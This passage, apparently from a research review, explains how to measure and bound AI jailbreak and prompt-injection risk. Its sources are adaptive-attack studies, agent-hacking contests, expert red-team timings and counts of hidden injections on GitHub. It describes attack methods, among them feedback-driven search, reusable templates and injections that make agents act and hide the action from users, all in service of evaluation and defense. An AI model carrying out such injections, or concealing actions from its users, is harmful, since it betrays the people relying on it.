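A correlation ρ of 0.1 leaves about 379 effective runs and a bound of 0.8%, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 131 runs and a bound of 2.3%. A test with no successes cannot be used to estimate ρ, so the tester has to take a value from a similar test in which some attacks worked, or use the 4% bound.

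If repeated runs of each scenario are independent given that scenario's success rate, 720 runs without a successful attack bound the average success rate across the 72 tested scenarios at about 0.4%. The bound doesn't cover other scenarios, which attackers can choose. The test is also weak evidence about any single scenario, because ten clean runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

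Zhang and colleagues had a real case of this kind. Random spelling changes never got past the self-check on Qwen or Gemma in 10,000 attempts on each model, spread over 100 goals. Treating those attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.03% per attempt. The team counted goals instead, and put the upper limit on ASR@100 at 3.6%. (The limit is a little above 3/100 because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

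They also warn about the bootstrap, a popular method that measures uncertainty by generating many new datasets from the observed one. A goal with no successes in the real data has none in any generated dataset, so the bootstrap has the same error as the plug-in estimate. If no attempt succeeded on any goal, the interval runs from zero to zero. They simulated tests with 100 goals, 100 attempts per goal and a true success rate of 1% per attempt. The bootstrap's 95% intervals for ASR@100 contained the true value in only 4% of the simulated tests.

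### Forecasting the riskiest query

Failed attempts are more informative if the tester can measure how close each one came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method based on this idea. A query that the model refuses usually still has a small chance of getting a harmful answer. A developer can read the probability of a specified answer directly from the model's calculations, without waiting for the model to give it. The aim is to test perhaps 900 queries and forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be.

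The method converts each query's probability p of producing the harmful answer into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. To forecast the worst of n queries, the tester extends the line to a share of 1/n and converts the score at that point back into a probability.

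The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws come from. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a given score falls exponentially at the top end, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. The choice of the Gumbel over the other two types is unproven and rests on an analogy with how models improve during training and on the observed fit.

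The line implies that −log p for the riskiest query falls as a power of n, so a risk too small to notice can quickly become large as n grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of drawing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ p has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, the riskiest of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 100 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance.

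To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They sent the queries to two Claude models from 2024 and to the base versions of those models, which had not had safety training. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast 90,000 queries from 900. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low in 72%. (Jones and colleagues call this baseline log-normal, but it is a different distribution from Biroli's, and it concerns the most dangerous queries, whereas his forecasts depend on the hardest goals.)

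The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten. Since 72% were off by less than one, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Even if a developer multiplied a forecast by ten to be safe, it would sometimes still be far too low.

The method was a little better at forecasting the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one answer. From 1,000 queries, it predicted this chance for up to 500,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. The chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

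Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which understates the risk because a model can give the same information in many ways. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those containing a key piece of information. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether its probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. This version doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes far more compute.

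Each line is fitted to only ten points, so the forecast depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. That may be reasonable where nobody is trying to cause harm. For example, Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of many ordinary instructions from businesses, and those instructions don't change in response to the model's answers. For misuse, they considered only attackers who do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. An attacker who learns from refusals can make later queries more dangerous than early ones, and a line fitted to the early ones would then underestimate the risk.

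## Experiments in which attackers learn from failure

The earlier upper bound, in which a tester compounds the average single-attempt rate and gets a figure that is at worst too high, holds only if each goal's chance of success stays fixed. An attacker who learns from refusals breaks that condition. Write p₁ for the chance that the first attempt at a goal succeeds, p₂ for the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. Then

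chance of at least one breach in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

The textbook formula is the special case in which all these chances are equal. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures something like p₁ and gives no information about p₅₀, because somebody wrote the attacks before seeing how this defense responds to them.

The table compares three hypothetical attackers. The first has a constant 1% chance of success per attempt. The second also starts at 1%, but its chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after every failure. The third has no chance for the first 50 attempts, then works out how the defense operates and has a 5% chance on each later attempt.

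| Attempts | Constant 1% | Rising from 1% | Zero, then 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 0% |
| 50 | 39% | 83% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.8% | 92% |

A single-attempt test cannot distinguish the first two attackers, and a tester who stopped at 50 attempts would rate the third harmless. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something like the third case. An automated attacker ran campaigns of 500 rounds, and the strongest defenses that relied on the model's own judgment held for 247 to 277 rounds before they collapsed. After 200 rounds without a successful attack, a tester using the rule of three would have put the success rate below 1.5% per attempt, but that rule also assumes a constant chance of success.

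The sorting effect described earlier works in the other direction, because the goals that remain after the first attempts are the harder ones. A measured curve shows the net result of the two effects.

### Twelve published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three of the defenses change the instructions given to the model, three train the model on known attacks, four add a guard classifier, and two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

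Every attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed a text, scored the system's response and revised the text. The team ran this loop with four kinds of search. The first used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the model's calculations. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its own results. In the third, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts so far, and in the fourth, people in a contest wrote and revised the attacks. For each defense, the team chose the searches it expected to work best.

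Attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. A standard set of attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and the rewriting search raised this to 96%. The next table gives more results for that search on 80 agent tasks. The "fixed attack" column shows results for one standard injection text, while the search could make up to 800 queries per task.

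| Defense | Protected model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting, which marks the text to trust | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| MELON, which reruns the task without the user's request and compares the actions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard, a guard classifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |

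In the top row, GPT-5 Mini had no added defense and still blocked the fixed attack every time, so anyone who added a useless defense to it could have reported an attack success rate of zero.

Across combinations of model and defense, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110. These medians understate the typical effort because they exclude tasks on which the search never succeeded. Human contest participants and the automated search both attacked 29 scenarios. The participants together broke all 29 and the search broke 69%, but hundreds of people had tried and the search had only one run at each scenario.

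### How much of the increase comes from learning

The adaptive attacker both learns from failure and gets many more attempts than the fixed one, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of learning. The search wrote its candidates in batches of eight, and the median successful attack against Spotlighting took 14 queries. About half of the successes therefore came within the first two batches, when the attacker had seen very little feedback. Those successes probably owe more to texts written for the particular task than to learning from failure. On GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 queries, so the attacker had more feedback to learn from.

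In the reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel, one of the two defenses with a hidden check, the attacker's early proposals all scored badly. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which holds the number of queries constant. The same attacking model targeted one of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models in two ways: with independent attempts, and with sequential attempts in which it could see the earlier results. The sequential attacker achieved more goals, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

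*CoER* (2026) measures how much an attacker gains from feedback in a very short attack. With at most three injections per case, a trained attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases against a small open model. When the experimenters removed its memory and its view of the results, it succeeded in 29.57%. Most of its success therefore did not depend on feedback, which is unsurprising with only three injections. The difference between the two rates may overstate the value of feedback to attackers in general, because this attacker had been trained to use it.

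### Objections to the twelve-defense study

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power, which a critic could call unrealistic. They reply that they were testing whether a defense works, and that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker who knows the system's design. In their view, a defense that an attacker can break with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics chips is not secure in the way that good encryption is. Their query counts are a better answer for a deployer, because 58 attempts would use up about three accounts in the earlier example, where each failed attempt carried a 5% chance of a ban.

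Another objection is that some attackers in the experiments could see inside the system. The paper used gradients against only one defense, RPO, and reinforcement learning did slightly better there (98% versus 96%), which partly answers the objection. But an outside attacker often can't see the model's internal probabilities, which several of the reinforcement-learning attacks used as a score, or a guard classifier's confidence, which the search against those classifiers received.

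Later evidence suggests that gradients give attackers little advantage. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a gradient attack with a search that used only the model's responses. On a small open model, the gradient attack succeeded 24.1% of the time and the search 45.2%. Access to the target still mattered, because attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. An attacker who has to practice on the real target is easier to detect.

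The paper has a weaker answer to the objection that it tested components, mostly from academic work, instead of complete production systems. One of the twelve defenses, Google's Model Armor, is a commercial product, and the search beat it on 90% of tasks when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. But no provider was watching for repeated attacks or closing accounts. The selection of defenses also favored the attacker. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the agent plans its actions before reading outside content, because the attacks would have failed by design in most of their scenarios. The study is strong evidence against defenses that depend on a model to recognize hostile text, but it provides little evidence about other designs.

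### Automated attackers against the models of 2026

Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative recent test, in which 16 cooperating agents attacked each of 100 simulated tasks. The agents shared notes, saw one another's best attempts, and could together query the defending model up to 320 times per task. An attack succeeded if the model took a specified action unrelated to the user's request. The actions were harmless, so a model could not pass just by recognizing a dangerous action.

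With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, injections succeeded on 99% of tasks against three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. Argon was also the most robust defender. Injections against it succeeded on 13% of tasks within 150 queries and 34% within 320.

These two points allow a check on whether attempts became more effective. If every task had a fixed chance of falling on each attempt, Jensen's inequality would limit how far the losses could grow:

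share unbroken after 320 ≥ (share unbroken after 150)^(320/150)

The right-hand side is what the textbook formula gives when all tasks are equally hard. The table shows the resulting upper limit on the share of tasks broken.

| Defending model | Broken within 150 queries | Broken within 320 queries | Ceiling if chances are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% | 90% |
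| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% | 26% |

The random retries of Hughes and colleagues fell far below this kind of ceiling, but the adaptive attackers reached or passed it. With 100 tasks, the eight-point excess on Argon could be chance. But if the tasks varied in difficulty and the attackers learned nothing, reaching the ceiling on all three models would be unlikely.

The attackers also learned from one task to the next. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored strategies, it broke 65% of tasks within 150 queries. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them on later tasks, it broke 95%. Reusing strategies raised the success rate of a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 9% to 39%. So an attacker's chance of achieving a particular goal can depend on how many other goals it has already achieved, and none of the earlier models of θ includes this dependence.

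A less skilled attacker can produce a curve of the opposite shape. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. A response counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The main adaptive attack had three rounds of refinement, and about half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round. Sorting, in which the easiest requests succeed early and leave the harder ones for later rounds, evidently had a larger effect than the attacker's learning.

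Franco reports that fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8, while the adaptive attack achieved 8.5% of goals. The first rate is per attempt and the second is per goal, so the fiftyfold difference between them exaggerates the adaptive attack's advantage. Each goal received six disguised attempts, so the 80 successes could cover at most 1.0% of goals. The adaptive attack was therefore at least eight times as successful per goal.

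Feedback also helped attackers much more against Fable 5 than against the newer Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5, a single persuasive rewording achieved 0.4% of goals and the adaptive attack achieved 5.0%. Against Fable 5.1, the figures were 7.6% and 8.8%. Part of this difference may come from Franco's use of a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. He tested the models without the filters and monitoring of a production system.

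### What a curve adds to a percentage

A curve of success against queries shows how quickly an attacker's success rate rises with more attempts. Compounding the single-attempt rate can overestimate or underestimate that rise. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Compounding that rate gives 98% within 20 attempts, but the actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A buyer who saw only one averaged percentage would miss both the slow growth in the first setting and the difference between the two settings.

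The curve also depends on the attacker. In the DeepMind test, three weaker Gemini models attacked Argon with 150 queries each and failed on all 100 tasks. When Argon attacked itself with the same number of queries, it succeeded on 13. Argon would have had a perfect score if only the weaker models had been used as attackers. Query counts alone therefore do not measure an attacker's budget, because queries from a stronger model are more effective.

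An adaptive attack is not necessarily strong, either. GPT-Red, the attacking model that Wallace and colleagues trained, succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from an earlier public contest, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Anthropic ran a fixed set of human-written attacks from a newer contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and found a 20% chance of success within 15 attempts. The scenarios differed and Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI, but the contrast is a reason to want results from an attacker that the developer did not train against.

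### Defenses that held

The defense that most clearly withstood repeated attacks is a filter on the model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, attackers tried to make the model disclose protected information. The filter let through no leaks in 15,000 adaptive attacks, while every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. Filtering is easier when the forbidden output is known in advance than when harm can take many forms.

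Anthropic's combination of probes and an action classifier for browser agents also kept attackers from succeeding against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the scenarios. By the rule of three, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to an attacker of the same strength. Anthropic says the layers fail independently because they act at different points, but a test with no breaches cannot confirm this.

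The evidence for Progent, which enforces a policy on an agent's actions from outside the model, is weaker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and it was a weak test of the defense, since it did worse than the standard attack.

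The plan-first defenses that Nasr and colleagues left out have the strongest argument in their favor. If an agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads an email, nothing in the email can add a step. This protection comes from the agent's design rather than from a low θ measured in a test, so repeated attempts do not weaken it. However, the design makes the agent less useful, because many of the tasks people want to delegate, such as dealing with new email, require the agent to read first and decide afterward.

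## What human attackers achieved in contests and against live systems

Experiments with automated attackers leave out human attackers, whom deployers worry about most. In public contests, thousands of people try to break a system for a prize. Tests by paid experts measure how long a good attack takes to develop, and records from live systems give some idea of how often people try to attack them.

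### Every goal fell, at 3.4% per attempt

The largest contest ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, on Gray Swan's platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents that ran on 22 models. Each agent had a simulated job, and participants tried to make it do something its instructions ruled out. For example, they tried to make an agent acting as a medical clerk disclose another patient's records, or a calendar assistant delete a year of appointments. In some of the 44 scenarios they talked to the agent directly, and in others they planted instructions in data that it read.

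Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Participants achieved every goal on every model, even though the agents stopped more than 96% of attempts.

The two results are consistent. The 44 goals and 22 models make 968 pairings, and each pairing received about 1,900 attempts on average, of which about 64 succeeded. Even if each attempt had only a 0.2% chance of success, 1,900 attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The 100% figure therefore reflects the number of attempts as much as the weakness of the agents.

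The paper's headline rates are per user session, in which a participant could make several attempts. By that measure, attackers succeeded 12.7% of the time, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect injections. The 12.7% differs from the contest's 3.4% and 100% rates because each uses a different denominator. If the 12.7% covers all sessions together, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging fewer than four attempts each.

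The number of successes is probably somewhat too high. Programs and language models judged the attempts, and participants could appeal rejections, ultimately to a human judge, but nobody had a reason to appeal a wrongly accepted attempt. For example, in one scenario the agent was not supposed to speak French, and a participant passed by getting it to write "week-end" 100 times.

### Curves made from winning attacks

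Zou and colleagues also published curves of success after 1, 10 and 100 queries, which look like the earlier experiments' ASR@N curves but measure something else.

The team filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of model and goal, which left 4,700 attacks, or about 107 per goal. They ran these on 19 models and counted the goals for which at least one attack worked. A single query was enough for 20% to 60% of goals, depending on the model. With ten queries, the share approached 100% for most models.

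Each query in these curves is an attack that had already worked on some model, whereas contest participants needed about 29 attempts for each success. A hundred queries use up nearly all the attacks available for a goal. If the model was attacked in the contest, those attacks normally include some that had already worked on it. The curves therefore describe an attacker who starts with a set of proven attacks, and a deployer can't compare them with a curve for fresh attempts.

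An attacker who reuses stored attacks is realistic once attacks circulate. The stored attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which are the fairest test because they were not in the contest, so none of the attacks were developed against them.

### A contest that required concealment

A second contest on Gray Swan's platform, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested only indirect injections. Unlike the first, it counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it from the user in its final answer. The contest lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes.

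| | 2025 contest | Contest published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successful attempts | over 62,000 (3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Average attempts per model and goal | about 1,900 | about 600 |
| Share of goals achieved on the most resistant model | 100% | 35% |

Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants achieved all 37 goals on Gemini and 13 of them on Opus 4.5, where they made about 12,000 attempts. If they had spread those attempts evenly and every goal had the same 0.5% chance per attempt, they would have achieved about 30 goals. Some of that gap may come from participants returning to goals they already knew how to achieve. The rest is the effect that Jensen's inequality predicts when some goals are harder than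 others.

The official rates count only attempts in which the model both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so they understate how often the action itself occurred, which matters to a deployer who cares about the action whether or not the user notices. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

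Other features of the contest made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the whole conversation into which they were inserting text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organizers also asked providers to switch off any additional filters. But in each attempt, an attacker could try to influence the agent only once, not over a longer exchange. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for one-shot attacks.

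The number of participants also overstates how many people the defenses were mainly tested against. The 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

### What beats one model often beats another

Both teams took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. These tests are the most direct evidence available on correlated failures between AI models.

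Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and goal, 2,679 in all, and tried them on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. If models failed independently, those attacks would have beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1% of the time, the rate for ordinary attempts on that model, but they beat it at least 44% of the time.

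Attacks sometimes failed when rerun, even on the model they had first beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, reruns succeeded at least half the time. An attack that had beaten Opus was therefore about as likely to beat a competitor's model as a rerun was to succeed on the Claude and GPT models.

Attacks hardly transferred in the other direction. Of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore learns little about a strong model by practicing on a weak one, but an attack that beats the strongest model will probably work on nearly every other model. Zou and colleagues found the same asymmetry a year earlier, and found that attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer.

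The 44% to 81% range may reflect more than shared weakness. The 44 attacks came from at most 13 goals, which may be easy to achieve on every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of why separately written programs fail together. Participants could also reuse ideas across models, so some attacks may have been adapted to several models before they were recorded as successes on Opus. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, especially if several are variations on one text.

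If a company uses a second provider's model to check the first, a large share of the inputs that get past a strong model will also get past the other, whatever the cause. The company would do better to add a safeguard that works differently, such as a limit on what the agent is allowed to do.

Some attacks also transferred between goals. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant. Together they achieved 21 of the 41 goals and succeeded against nine models, but this does not mean that the template worked for each of those goals on each of those models. In the 2025 contest, a template with a blank for the harmful request achieved 58% of the tested goals on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

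On most models, successes in the 2026 contest accumulated at a fairly steady rate per attempt. On Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the rate rose sharply at about the time participants found templates that worked widely. A tester who had stopped before then would have reported a lower success rate and had no warning that it would rise.

### One attack counted thousands of times

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a system has, because a single participant can produce 63 successes from one template. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sponsored the 2025 contest, says the contest "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities", but that figure counts successful attacks. Participants could win prizes for the quantity of their successes, so they had an incentive to reuse whatever worked. The organizers of the later contest removed exact copies of an attack on the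 same model and goal, but an attack with one changed word still counted as new.

Automated attackers show the same pattern. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study that Zorz reported on, ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small Qwen model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working injections and broke 69% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33%.

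The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods absent from the training data. The most successful method succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 27.5% against the other.

This result is suggestive, but the difference is only 19 tasks against 11 out of 40, which could be due to chance. When the team repeated the comparison with another training method and another model, the larger collection did worse in two of three comparisons and better in one, each time by only one or two tasks. Zorz adds that the 40 tasks were ones that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen model, so the percentages do not apply to agents in general.

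He et al. have better evidence for the repetition itself. They used a language model to describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring strategies. They measured how well the strategies found so far explained a set of outside attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, at regular intervals during each generator's run. On the Qwen model, RL-Hammer leveled off at about 0.20. PISmith stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals, although it continued to find working injections. A third generator, which the team rewarded for using new strategies, reached about 0.60. Another language model assigned the scores, so the exact values are less reliable than the difference in trend.

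Both older generators had incentives for variety, but these rewarded differences in wording. RL-Hammer could earn the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues' check on distinct answers, described earlier, would not detect this problem either, because the texts and answers do differ.

A deployer estimating the expected number of breaches should count every copy of an attack, because the thousandth use does as much damage as the first. Counting distinct strategies is better for a developer who wants to know how much of the problem remains after a fix. If 5,000 of 7,000 attacks rely on one trick, blocking it removes 71% of the attacks but perhaps only one of 20 weaknesses.

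### Hours and dollars instead of percentages

Some testers measure how much work it takes to find one attack that works reliably, which avoids the question of what to count. This suits jailbreaks for serious misuse. Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks that would help a user through a harmful process with many steps, rather than a single rude or toxic answer.

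AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer of two models released six months apart. In December 2025, Davies, who leads the red team, gave the times as 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer one. Jailbreaks also took longer for biological misuse (5 hours) than for other harmful content (10 minutes), presumably because developers concentrate their safeguards where the harm would be worst. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

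A later figure is similar. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to a New York Times article that appeared in The Star in May 2026 as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In another test, the team used a program to send thousands of prompts to a system. An hour of expert work can therefore include a very large number of attempts, which a provider might notice and stop.

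These times are more uncertain than they look. Suppose testers are equally likely to find a jailbreak at any moment of a search. If two models were equally hard to break and the testers searched each once, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first about once in 43 tries. The gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours is therefore decent evidence of improvement, even in the worst case where each figure comes from a single search. A gap between six and seven hours would not be evidence of improvement.

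Some attackers also succeed much sooner than the average. If the average is seven hours, one expert has a 13% chance of finding a jailbreak in the first hour. If 20 equally skilled people search independently for an hour, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, reusing it takes almost no effort, as in the reuse model described earlier. That model's example had four universal attacks a year, which would take 28 hours of expert work to find at seven hours each.

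Developers collect similar data through bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report successful attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's guard classifiers, describes the rules of one such program. Participants receive eight harmful questions and look for one method that gets detailed answers to all of them. An answer counts if it earns at least half the score of an answer from the same kind of model without safeguards. Participants report their own working time, which nobody can verify.

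Some people use their free access for things other than attacks, so the program counts only queries from users for whom the classifiers refuse more than 5% of requests. This filter is sensible, but it would also exclude an attacker whose method worked so well that the classifiers rarely refused a request.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, measures attackers' effort in dollars. FAR.AI tested four models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It found reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests show only that a reliable jailbreak for either of the last two would cost more than the testers spent. Franco's successes against Fable 5 are consistent with this result because he counted successes on individual requests and tested without the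 production filters.

Expert guidance can make jailbreaks easier to find. FAR.AI compared random combinations of known techniques with combinations chosen under expert guidance. On the two weaker models, the expert-guided combinations produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A new model version can improve in only one area. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the method, reports that Grok 4.5 blocked the biological jailbreaks that expert guidance had found in Grok 4.3, but had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other area.

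FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, while Anthropic's bounty program requires it to work on all eight of the program's questions. Because these definitions differ, a buyer can't rank two products by comparing hours from one program with dollars from another, even after converting the hours into wages.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

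Contests and expert tests take place on systems set up for the purpose. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a 2026 challenge in which the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to attack an assistant with a real email account. The assistant, Fiu, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to a file of secrets. Anyone could email it and try to make it reveal them. After the challenge reached the front page of Hacker News, over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and none of them got the secrets.

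Fiu's only special protection was a few lines of instructions not to reveal credentials, run commands from emails or send data elsewhere. Irarrázaval concluded that simple instructions work with a capable model. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failed attacks would put the success rate below 0.05% per email.

However, the senders had an unusually hard task. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to answer emails, because answering thousands of them would have cost too much. Fiu was able to reply, so an attacker had to persuade it to break that rule as well as the rule about secrets. More importantly, a sender whose attack failed got no reply, so he couldn't tell whether Fiu had recognized the attack, misunderstood it or come close to obeying. Senders made about three attempts each, mostly without feedback, and the earlier experiments showed how much more an attacker can do with it. Irarrázaval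 considers 20 emails in a back-and-forth exchange more dangerous than 20 separate ones, and says he would let Fiu reply to everything if he had unlimited credit.

The emails were not independent tests either, because Fiu at first read them in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch led it to treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval then had Fiu read each email separately. But by about the 500th email, Fiu's memory also included a note that the volume of attacks suggested a security exercise. An assistant that receives one malicious email among hundreds of ordinary ones does not get these warnings.

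The email trial also covered only one model and one goal, and the same model did much worse in the computer-use tests described earlier. The trial is good evidence that casual attackers without feedback will rarely extract a secret from a well-instructed assistant on a strong model, but it doesn't show that a determined attacker who can see the assistant's responses would also rarely succeed.

Some of the damage was unrelated to secrets. Google suspended Fiu's account for three days because the traffic looked like fraud. Running the model cost more than $500, or at least eight cents for every email that reached it, while the senders paid nothing.

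### How often people attack live systems

In the three weeks of the 2026 contest, participants made 272,000 attempts. Researchers who look for injections in the wild find far fewer.

For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but passes on to AI agents. Many projects there now use such agents to sort new reports or review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write text that the agents will read. Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Two thirds were projects' messages to their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items searched.

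Those 43 attacks were concentrated on attractive targets, with 19 aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine of the 43 named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied how it worked. The most common aim was to steal passwords or access tokens.

A deployer who used the average rate could therefore be badly wrong. Google's gemini-cli project received four of the attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's items in sequence, and those numbers rose by 7,328 over that time, so the three attacks after the first amount to roughly one in 2,400 items. This is over a thousand times the average rate. Three attacks are too few for a precise estimate, and the project stands out because people attacked it, but its rate shows how far one system can be from the average.

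The service in the earlier example receives a million inputs a day. At GitHub's average rate, it would receive a hostile input about every three days, and a defense that stops 99% of them would let through about one a year. At gemini-cli's rate, it would receive about 400 hostile inputs a day, and the same defense would let through about four of them each day.

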